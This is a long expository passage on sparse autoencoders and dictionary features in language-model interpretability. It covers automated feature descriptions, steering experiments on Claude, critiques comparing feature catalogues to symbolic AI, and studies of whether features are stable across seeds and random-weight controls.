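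The text used at this stage can also leave some features undescribed, because the describing model has no examples of a feature that is never active. Paulo and colleagues used web text cut into passages of 256 tokens, and 15% of the features in one dictionary of about 131,000 were never active on it. On text closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1% were never active.

Finally, a language model scores each description by using it to make predictions about new passages. In the older method, simulation, the model predicts the feature's strength on every token, and the score measures how well these predictions correlate with the real values. Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that need less compute. In detection, the model is given a whole passage and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, it is given passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether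 the marks are in the right places. A description that identifies the right word but leaves out the context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

The choice of score can change which descriptions look good. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scores high under simulation because it covers every active case, even though it also covers many inactive ones. None of these scores can settle how well descriptions hold up on unfamiliar text.

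Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model write words connected with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern. To test a proposed description of such a feature, they compare text the model writes normally with text it writes when they alter the feature, and measure how much more likely the description seems given the altered text.

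### A one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues published the first detailed demonstration of the method in October 2023. They studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, which is tiny by modern standards, and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activations. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary with 4,096 features.

One of the authors, Adam Jermyn, rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because a neuron that responds to several things can seem to respond to only one if judged only by its strongest activations. He scored each out of 14, based on how confident he was in his interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the active tokens and the tokens that the feature or neuron made more likely to come next. The median neuron scored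 0, meaning he couldn't suggest what it might represent. The median score for features, which he rated one band of activation strength at a time, was 12.

Jermyn was the only rater, and he had a stake in the project. The comparison also left out 460 of the 4,096 features that were never or almost never active, and the rarely active ones usually made no sense. But the difference in scores is so large that these problems probably don't account for it. Claude's descriptions led to the same conclusion. Claude was right 74% of the time when it guessed, from a description alone, which tokens a feature would make more likely, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for random guessing.

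The best-known feature from this model responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No neuron was equivalent to the feature, and the one whose activity matched it most closely responded to a mixture of languages.

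A dictionary might reflect patterns in the text more than what the model has learned. To check for this, Bricken and colleagues also shuffled the model's weights at random and trained a new dictionary on the shuffled model. The new dictionary contained many features for single tokens such as "file", but the researchers couldn't make much sense of its other features.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues tested whether the method would work on a large commercial model. They trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary were never active, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. That left the largest dictionary with about 12 million working features.

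One feature in the largest dictionary responds to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the dictionary was trained only on text. Another language model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about a thousand of the feature's activations from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations fitted the description well, and weaker ones included other landmarks. Templeton and colleagues had picked this feature and three others for detailed study because they were easy to interpret, so these ratings don't describe the typical feature. A separate comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons also favoured the features.

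Templeton and colleagues then steered Claude by holding one feature at a time at a chosen strength while it wrote. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature responds to errors in computer code, such as a misspelled variable or division by zero, but not to a misspelling in ordinary English. With this feature at three times its maximum, Claude produced an error message for code that had no errors. With it at a large negative strength, Claude predicted the output that faulty code would have given without the fault. A third feature responds to functions that add numbers. When they raised it while Claude was reading a function that multiplies 1 by 2, Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returned a sum.

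These results are good evidence that the directions affect Claude's output in ways that fit their descriptions. They are weaker evidence about what Claude does normally, because the interventions used feature strengths well beyond those in ordinary text. Turning off features that are already active avoids this problem. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". Of the active features, the two with the largest effect on how likely Claude was to continue with "sad" rather than "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness.

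### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation, but it doesn't show how the model gets from one activation to the next. Researchers who trace circuits, the chains of features that lead to an output, therefore often use a related tool called a transcoder. Each layer of a typical language model has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which is a block of neurons. A transcoder takes the MLP's input x and tries to reproduce its output y through a sparse set of features, so its reconstruction loss is ‖y − ŷ‖² instead of ‖x − x̂‖². McDougall and colleagues explain that this makes the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another linear, as long as the attention patterns are held fixed. Suppose an earlier feature has a strength of 2, and the dot product of its decoder direction with a later feature's encoder direction is 0.3. The earlier feature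 then adds 0.6 to the later one's reading, before any rescaling between layers. A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output, and a cross-layer transcoder lets one feature contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), people labelled transcoder features by hand from the inputs that activated them most. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", so transcoders don't always find something new.

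### Dictionaries in 2025 and 2026

The 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude, from 2024, appears to be the largest reported. Gao and colleagues' dictionary for GPT-4, from the same year, had 16 million features, but only 7% were inactive. That left about 15 million working features, more than the Claude dictionary had.

More recent projects have mostly covered more models and layers instead of building larger dictionaries. *Gemma Scope 2*, released in December 2025, covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights. Most of its dictionaries have about 16,000 or 256,000 features, and the largest have about a million. Google DeepMind (2025) said it believed this was the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab, and stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce it. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) similarly covers several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models,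 with up to about 128,000 features per layer.

Each of these dictionaries normally needs its own set of descriptions. *SharedSAE* (2026) instead trains one dictionary for several language models, with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. Researchers can later add another model by training only its encoder, decoder and constants, and can reuse the existing descriptions. This saves work but assumes that a description written for one model is also right for another.

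Even with a description for every feature, someone has to decide which ones matter. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern "boring" matters such as syntax. To leave fewer to read, its researchers tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of a conversation before training the autoencoder. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* change the naming step more radically by training Claude to explain its own activations in words, rather than giving each feature one fixed description.

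## Is explaining a network by named features the old approach over again?

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith, who was working on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, warned that researchers might be repeating an old mistake. Earlier AI programs consisted of rules that people wrote by hand, and he suggested that people were now finding and labelling the rules inside a trained network instead. The comparison is a good objection to the hope of explaining everything a network does by listing its features, but a much weaker objection to using features to look for particular things.

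### Smith's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions. Smith calls this the weak linear representation hypothesis and accepts it.
2. A complete catalogue of features would explain a network only if two further claims were true. Networks would have to represent all features, or the vast majority, as directions (the strong linear representation hypothesis). Each direction would also need a single meaning that people could understand without studying the rest of the network (the monosemanticity assumption).
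3. The examples found so far don't establish either claim, and there are reasons to doubt both.
4. Older AI research made a similar assumption about minds and failed, and it did not fail because it had too few parts.
5. Researchers should therefore distrust any plan that begins with finding and understanding all the features.

The two claims in step 2 make up the strong feature hypothesis, and either could be true without the other. A network might compute entirely with directions, many of which mean nothing to people. Or people might be able to understand every part of a network, but only after discovering that it stores those parts in a format more complicated than directions.

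Smith isn't sure that many researchers would defend the strong feature hypothesis if someone stated it plainly, but he thinks their plans depend on it. Elhage and colleagues, for example, suggested listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe. Researchers also rate dictionaries by how many of their features people can interpret from the text that activates them, which makes sense only if that text reveals what a feature means.

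There are several reasons to doubt that every direction has one meaning. One is that it is hard to say what a simple concept is. Even "dog" might be a compound of all the breeds, and it isn't obvious whether a network should have a feature for dogs, one for greyhounds, or both. Another is that a network can use a variable that doesn't match anything in the text. Smith's example is a counter that tracks the steps of an internal procedure within a single pass through the network. Researchers have apparently found features for "nth item in a list", but those track something a reader can see on the page. Smith doesn't claim that anyone has found a counter of the kind he describes, only that it would be odd if such variables never occurred.

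His most concrete example comes from his own work on how Pythia, a family of small language models, handles sentences with relative clauses. In "The keys that the man lost are on the table", for example, the model has to produce "are" because "keys" is plural. Several dictionary features seemed to encode whether a noun was singular or plural. But when he looked at the text that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset, many seemed to be about something more specific. A description based on that text would have missed what the features were doing in these sentences. Smith concludes that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and that this use may vary.

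### Symbolic AI and its critics

The old approach is symbolic AI, which dominated the field in the 1970s. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of its founders, proposed that a machine could be intelligent by applying formal rules to symbols that stood for things in the world. PLANTING, a program that advised farmers on machinery, is a modest example.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this could not work. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he used the term "ontological assumption" for the idea that everything essential to intelligent behaviour can be understood in terms of "determinate independent elements". One of his examples is the sentence "The idea is in the pen", which people discussing promising authors understand at once. A program with rules about which objects fit into pigpens, playpens and fountain pens could only reject the sentence or guess, because an idea has no size.

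If a programmer added a rule for this use of "in", the program would need a second rule to recognise the conversations where the first applied, and a third for applying the second. The regress stops only if the program reaches elements that mean the same thing in every context. Dreyfus saw no reason to believe the human world contains such elements.

The AI researcher Seymour Papert objected in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, on the website Daily Papert, that criticism of this kind would matter only if computers had to follow such simple models. Language models are evidence for Papert's point, since they handle odd sentences without anyone having written rules for them, but also for Dreyfus's, since their makers succeeded by giving up on writing the rules. Neither man's argument settles whether a trained network contains context-free elements that someone could find.

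Dreyfus and his brother Stuart took up that question in 1988, when neural networks were becoming popular again and researchers had begun to look for features in them. Their paper *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* discusses a network that Geoffrey Hinton had trained on family relationships. A few of its hidden neurons roughly matched features that people use, such as generation and nationality. Most matched nothing recognisable, and even the interpretable ones varied with other features.

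Dreyfus and Dreyfus granted that people could describe any such network using features if they were willing to invent names. Each neuron in the first hidden layer responds to some set of input patterns, so people can name that set. Each neuron in the next layer responds to certain combinations of the first layer's features, so people can name those too. But if the network learned one more association, some neurons would respond to different sets and need new names. They concluded that the original features had not captured the essential structure of the subject.

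This is an early version of the present dispute, but it concerns single neurons in very small networks. One new example might barely change a large network, and directions might be more stable than neurons. The brothers' argument is most useful as a prediction that researchers can now test.

### Tacit representation

Smith's doubts about the strong linear representation hypothesis come mainly from another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways in which a system can represent something. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a representation is explicit if the system physically stores it and uses it, like the entry "2 + 2 = 4" in a table of sums. It is implicit if it follows logically from explicit ones. A system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. It is tacit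 if the system is simply built to behave accordingly. A pocket calculator adds correctly without storing the rules of arithmetic or looking them up. The question, the answer and some interim results are explicit, but the knowledge of how to add is in the wiring.

Dennett also described a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could usually expect to chase the queen around the board. But this preference wasn't written anywhere in the program, so someone who searched its memory for a "get the queen out early" feature would have found nothing and might have wrongly concluded that the program had no such tendency.

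Smith uses chess in the same way. A network that plays legal moves may well have an explicit representation of the board, but that doesn't explain how it gets from the board to a legal move. A stored rule about knights would need some mechanism to apply it, and eventually a mechanism has to work without consulting a rule. He also considers a case where AlphaZero prefers one move to another because a search 200 moves deep gave better results for the first. Some variable presumably records the choice, but perhaps only the whole search represents the reasons. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. He offers the example only as proof that a system can compute something without representing it explicitly.

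In a later review of his own essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong". If a model understands a concept by activating a feature, he asked, how does the feature understand the concept? He thought this regress was probably always fatal to versions of the hypothesis that include monosemanticity.

The regress shows that a list of features can't explain a network by itself. Pointing to an "Arabic" feature doesn't explain how a model recognises Arabic. The feature might depend only on the alphabet, or also on grammar, which would be much harder to explain. But the regress doesn't show that features are the wrong units. An engineer who could read a calculator's interim results and trace the circuits between them would understand the calculator very well. Likewise, someone who favours features can keep most of their view by adding the connections between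 features to the explanation.

To refute this more careful view, a critic would need to find a mechanism that plainly does something useful but that nobody can describe in terms of directions. In the discussion below the essay, Smith cited a paper that found features which don't fit on a single line. He added that people could rescue the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely, which is a common move. A vaguer definition would also make the hypothesis harder to test.

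### Simple rules and hard cases

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviews several decades in which researchers built their own knowledge into programs. This helped at first and then stopped helping, and methods that used more computation eventually did better. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same pattern occurred in Go about twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

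Sutton's second lesson is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so people should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. Smith quotes this against the strong feature hypothesis. He suspects that a large graph of nameable features may be one of those simple ways, though he finds Sutton's attitude a bit defeatist.

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott quote Hinton's 2018 remark about explaining why a network detects a pedestrian in a picture. If there were simple rules for this, he said, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar argument from size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, whereas an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is more than a billion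 times smaller. If so short an explanation were adequate, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model.

They add that compression loses the edge cases. A rule that pedestrians are upright figures with two visible legs would cover most pedestrians but miss a person in a wheelchair. They argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule covers, and that the risks often lie in those cases.

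This is a strong argument against paragraph-long explanations, but a feature catalogue is far longer. Ten-word descriptions of all 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary would come to 340 million words, which would take a person about eleven years of full-time work to read at 250 words a minute. A catalogue of that size could include many rare cases, and people would look features up in it instead of learning it all. The difficulty returns when someone wants to know why the model made a particular decision, because hundreds of features may be active on a single token, and any summary short enough to be useful will leave most of them out.

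Hendrycks and Hiscott object to building up an explanation from a huge number of small parts, not to directions as such. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for meaningful patterns across many neurons and alter them to change a model's behaviour, for example to make it more honest. Their argument is compatible with the weak linear representation hypothesis.

### Features that people found and features that people chose

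The most natural reply to the comparison with symbolic AI is that nobody chose the features in a sparse autoencoder. This reply largely succeeds against the part of the comparison that rests on Sutton. He wants people to build in only general methods that can find good approximations, and says that the search "should be by our methods, not by us". A sparse autoencoder is such a method, and it can find features that nobody thought of.

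But researchers do choose the form of the answer. A sparse autoencoder will describe a network's activations using directions, only a few of them active at a time, whatever the network is doing. Dreyfus and Dreyfus noticed the same problem with networks themselves, where a designer's choice of architecture can prevent a network from ever finding certain generalisations. Interpretable features are therefore good evidence that some directions are meaningful, but not that the network uses nothing else. The reply supports neither half of the strong feature hypothesis.

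A better test would be whether large, well-tuned dictionaries converge on the same features, as they should if the network has one true set. In the discussion of his essay, Smith wrote that as far as he knew nobody had found evidence of this, even in toy models.

### Explaining a classifier and building one

One could also object to using the old failures as evidence, because they concerned building classifiers, and explaining one is a different job. If PLANTING lacked a rule for a new cutting disc, the farmer got bad advice, whereas a network can still use a feature missing from the catalogue and give the right answer, so only the explanation suffers.

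The distinction also weakens Hinton's remark, which is about rules that people could have written in advance. A pattern can be hard to discover but easy to read once a computer has found it. Nobody would have written a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, but Caruana's team easily read that pattern in their trained model.

The reply works as long as people only read the explanation. If a company blocks any request that activates a feature labelled "making explosives", the feature and its threshold are a classifier, and an unusually phrased request gets through if it doesn't activate the feature. Someone who deletes a feature to stop a model from lying depends on its label in the same way. The old failures matter directly in these uses. They may be harder to notice when people only read the explanation, because a wrong explanation of a correct answer causes no visible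 error.

### Using an incomplete catalogue

A more modest defence is that the strong feature hypothesis is false, but searching for features is still reasonable. Smith accepts much of this. In his later review, he described sparse autoencoders as useful for approximation and exploration, and no longer as a search for a network's true variables.

Even a perfect catalogue of features would not be enough to certify that a model is safe, because a dangerous property might not be explicitly represented in the model. Bacteria, for example, act much as if they had the goal of leaving many descendants, but nothing inside them represents that goal. Many separate behaviours together produce the effect. If a language model pursued an aim in this way, it could be dangerous even if every entry in the catalogue were accurate and harmless.

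So the defence works for people who want to find examples, but not for people who want to certify a model. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about edge cases matters a great deal for the many uses in between. Suppose a catalogue omits features that affect one request in 10,000. A researcher who checks its explanations on 300 random requests has a 97% chance of seeing no error. But if the model answers 100 million requests a day, the explanations will be wrong for about 10,000 of them. The number could be higher if people who want to misuse the model look for those cases.

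### What should happen if the old failures return

Hand-built classifiers failed because their lists of elements were incomplete, their detectors were unreliable, errors compounded, elements changed meaning with context, and people had to keep the lists up to date. Each cause leads to a separate prediction about learned features, so researchers can test the comparison one cause at a time.

If dictionaries lack elements that the network needs, the network should perform worse when researchers replace its activations with versions rebuilt from the dictionary. A classifier using only feature strengths should also do worse than one using the full activations, even with unlimited training data. Larger dictionaries should narrow both gaps without closing them. If the gaps disappeared as dictionaries grew, that would be strong evidence against this part of the comparison.

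If the detectors were unreliable, features would sometimes be inactive on inputs that clearly fit their descriptions, or active on inputs that don't. Both errors should be more common on unfamiliar kinds of text. For instance, a feature for mistakes in computer code might work well for popular programming languages but miss the same mistakes in a rare one.

Explanations that span many layers should be less accurate than those that span few, because errors compound. Suppose replacing one layer's activations with rebuilt ones leaves the model's predicted next word unchanged 98% of the time. If errors at different layers were independent, replacing the activations of thirty layers would leave it unchanged only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). A much smaller decline would mean the errors overlap or later layers correct them.

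Context should be less of a problem for dictionary features than it was for hand-designed ones. An edge detector measured the same thing on a street and on a lake, whereas a dictionary feature is computed from an activation that already reflects the surrounding words, so Claude's feature for coding errors can stay inactive on a misspelling in ordinary English. But if Smith is right about use, a feature's effects should still vary with context. Strengthening a "plural noun" feature might change "is" to "are" in one kind of sentence and do something unrelated in another, even though the description fits both. A classifier that relies on the feature could then fail in a new setting even if the feature is active exactly when its description applies.

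If learned features need as much upkeep as hand-written rules, further training should make many of their descriptions out of date. Dreyfus and Dreyfus expected a single new association to do this to the descriptions of some neurons. For a large model, a fairer test would be to train it on a substantial new subject, then count how many features still match their old descriptions and measure how much worse the old dictionary reconstructs the activations. If few features still matched, people would have to train and label a new dictionary for every new version of the model.

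## Are dictionary features found in the network or made by the method?

Smith knew of no evidence that large dictionaries converge on the same features. Several groups have since looked for it. They vary the random seed, the dictionary size or the text, and check whether the same features appear. They also use controls that should contain no learned features, either an untrained network or a dictionary with random directions.

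### Three colours and three shapes

A broad feature in a small dictionary often becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which researchers call splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A larger dictionary had three base64 features, for letters, digits and encoded plain text. This splitting seems harmless, since a person can still see what the three have in common.

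Dictionary size can also cause a more serious problem, as shown by an example from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025). Suppose every picture contains one shape (a circle, square or triangle) in one colour (red, green or blue). The network stores these six properties as perpendicular directions of length 1, so its activation for a blue square is blue + square.

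A dictionary with six entries can rebuild this activation using "blue" and "square", each at strength 1. The sparsity term in the loss adds up the strengths and multiplies the sum by λ, so the penalty is 2λ. A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each coloured shape. Its "blue square" direction is (blue + square)/√2, where the division keeps the length at 1, and a strength of √2 rebuilds the activation exactly. This reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. Some autoencoders instead penalise the number of active features, which is two with the first dictionary and one with the second.

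The encoder can also detect the nine compounds. If its row for "blue square" is √2(blue + square) and its constant is −√2, it outputs 1.41 for a blue square and 0 for every other picture, including blue circles and red squares. Both dictionaries therefore rebuild everything perfectly, and the loss does not penalise the three extra entries. Training favours the nine compounds once the dictionary has room for them, even if every later layer of the network uses colour and shape separately.

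### Absorption

A related fault can occur without the extra entries that compounds like these need. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied what happens when one feature always implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so its activation might be the sum of a "starts with S" direction and a "short" direction. If both features are active, the sparsity penalty is 2. But if the "short" entry also includes the S direction, the "starts with S" feature can stay inactive on this word, which lowers the penalty to 1.41 without adding an entry. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

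They first produced absorption with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. An autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one could occur only alongside another, absorption appeared in that pair, but the other two were unaffected.

They then found it in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. One dictionary feature was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a probe had found for the first letter S, about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But the "short" feature was about five times as strong, so it contributed about as much of the S direction as the main feature did. Setting it to zero damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other feature did. After Chanin and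 colleagues removed the S component from its direction, setting it to zero had no significant effect.

So the model had represented that "short" starts with S, and the exception existed only in the dictionary. This is a very clear case of something made by the method. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

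Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary could be "canonical", meaning that its features are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features each, and compared them by "stitching", which means moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. The error should fall if a feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks, and rise if it duplicates information already there, because the rebuilt activation then contains that information twice.

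Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no counterpart in the smallest with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Adding these to the smallest dictionary tended to reduce its reconstruction error. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smallest dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The other 879 mostly duplicated existing features, and Leask and colleagues could swap them in for their counterparts. The smallest dictionary was therefore incomplete, but the features it did contain could still be correct.

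Their second experiment gives more reason to doubt that features are basic units. They trained another, much smaller autoencoder on the 49,152 directions from a large dictionary instead of on activations. It had 2,304 entries and used about four of them for each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When a language model saw only the descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The smaller autoencoder's entries also resembled the features in an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

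This suggests that many features in large dictionaries are compounds, like "blue square". But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, leaving much of a typical feature unexplained. A network might also use Einstein as a separate unit and place it near "scientist" and "German" because they are related. Most of the parts on the list would fit Max Planck equally well, and a language model has to distinguish him from Einstein.

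### Changing only the random seed

An autoencoder's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed, which has nothing to do with the network under study. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and kept even the order of the data the same.

Features have no fixed order, so the researchers first had to match them across the two dictionaries. They used an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine Pythia dictionaries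 trained from different seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight.

These percentages are far above chance. Two random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of the smaller model, typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude, so 0.7 is essentially never a coincidence. Still, an explanation that depends on the random seed is awkward, particularly because some of the features that didn't recur were easy to describe, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of what the model truly uses.

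With only a few seeds, it is hard to tell whether a missing feature is usually missing or is missing by chance. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. They compared only decoder directions, again with a threshold of 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to this average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%.

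Removing stable features worsened the reconstruction much more than removing unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. Automatic descriptions of the unstable features mentioned substrings, such as fragments of words, 39% of the time, compared with 11% for the stable ones.

The unstable features were not simply noise, though. Suppose twenty rare features all lie in one plane. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane equally well, so two runs can both capture it without having any directions in common. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 shared a plane. The first 80 reappeared almost every time, but the 20 in the plane did so only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the space covered by the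 unstable features from one run also fit those from other runs well. However, the effective dimension of that space is around 60% of the whole, so knowing it narrows down the possible directions only moderately.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model then described 100 features from each dictionary, and the researchers scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing, the test with marked words. The scores for trained and random networks were very similar in many settings, especially in the largest model.

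A dictionary can find interpretable features even in a random network because the network still receives real text. The word "tasks" enters as the same list of numbers each time, and the random layers scramble it in a consistent way, so a dictionary can recover a feature for "tasks". This feature is easy to describe and gets an excellent score. When Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each word new random numbers every time it occurred, the scores fell to around chance.

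The features did differ in how abstract they were. In random networks, most features at every depth were active on one or a few particular words. In trained networks, features in later layers covered a wider variety of words, and some of these broad features still fitted their descriptions well. Bricken and colleagues had noticed much the same contrast in their one-layer model. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that dictionaries have captured what training adds, not that dictionaries miss it.

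Agreement between dictionaries trained with different seeds is a better test of whether features come from the network than description scores are. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, the descriptions could still score well, but very few features recurred reliably across seeds. This is good evidence that the stable features in the trained model depend on something it learned.

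### Dictionaries of random directions

One can also keep the trained network and randomize part of the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this for Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features per dictionary. One version fixed the decoder directions at random and trained only the rest. Another trained the decoder directions too, but kept their similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or more. A third fixed the encoder directions at random instead.

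The table gives two of their measurements. The first is the share of variation in the activations that the dictionary reconstructs. The second is a score for editing facts, such as changing Paris's country to Japan without changing the language its people speak. The columns come from two types of autoencoder.

| Dictionary | Variation rebuilt | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
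| Decoder kept near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The second row is weaker evidence against dictionary features than it seems, even though descriptions of those features also scored almost as well as those of fully trained ones (0.88 against 0.90). A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point is still far from random. It can be the sum of 0.8 times the starting direction and 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can therefore give it a similarity of 0.6 to almost any direction the network uses, compared with about 0.02 by chance in a model of this width. The fully random decoder is the fairer control, and it did clearly worse in both columns.

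The random decoder did as well as the trained one on a third test, however, in which Korznikov and colleagues picked the single feature that best separated two groups of text, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews. At one sparsity setting, both reached an accuracy of 0.70. Among tens of thousands of features, some will separate the groups by luck, so success on this test is weak evidence that the dictionary has learned the right directions.

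The same arithmetic may explain part of the disagreement between seeds. Suppose training pulls one feature in each of two dictionaries towards the same true direction, but both stop at a similarity of 0.8 to their own starting points. Each will then have a similarity of about 0.6 to the true direction, and their similarity to each other will be only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the usual rule would count them as different. Consistent with this, Korznikov and colleagues observed that directions tend to stay near where they began, and Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased agreement. But this probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because Gerasimov and colleagues still found about 8% of features unstable after training on ten billion tokens.

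Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four kinds of autoencoder all reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the activations. One recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. The test is harsher than real use in one way, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions are more crowded than 160 in Gemma's 2,304. Still, it shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well with mostly wrong features.

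### A theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest case that features are found in the network. They assume that a network represents a text x as f(x) = Az(x). The columns of A are fixed directions, which they call atoms, and z(x) lists the atoms' strengths, at most K of which are above zero. They prove that, under certain conditions, no other dictionary can rebuild every f(x) exactly with fewer than K active features, and that any smaller exact dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many.

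The proof assumes that atoms occur in every combination and that their strengths vary freely. This rules out the apparent counterexample of the nine coloured shapes, which need one active feature instead of two. Suppose a picture is blue at strength 1 but only faintly square, at 0.4. The "blue square" entry can get no closer than 0.7 of each, which leaves a squared error of 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, while the six basic entries rebuild the picture exactly. Compound entries are useful when the strengths of their parts rise and fall together. How often that happens in real networks is an empirical question.

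Real dictionaries are probably much smaller than the full set of atoms, so Peng and colleagues also proved what they call the recovery principle. Rank the atoms by how often they are active, and let pᵢ be the frequency of atom i. A nearly optimal dictionary of size m, with the right number of active features, will recover atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × (p₍ₘ₊₁₎ + p₍ₘ₊₂₎ + …)

where the bracket adds up the frequencies of all the atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fell as 1/i² and C were 1, it would cover only about 360 atoms in a dictionary of 131,072. Peng and colleagues recovered far more than that kind of minimum in simulations.

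The principle leads to three predictions. The tests used two embedding models, llama-embed-nemotron-8b and Google's gemini-embedding-2, which each turn a whole text into a single vector. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features.

The first prediction is that many features in small dictionaries persist in all larger ones. About 73% of the directions in the Gemini model's 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in all five larger dictionaries, as did 69% for the other model.

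Dictionaries trained on different text share the features that occur often in both texts. Between 26% and 59% of dictionary directions matched across pairs of datasets. With principal component analysis, an older technique that finds the directions of greatest variation, the median match was 1% and the highest was 15%.

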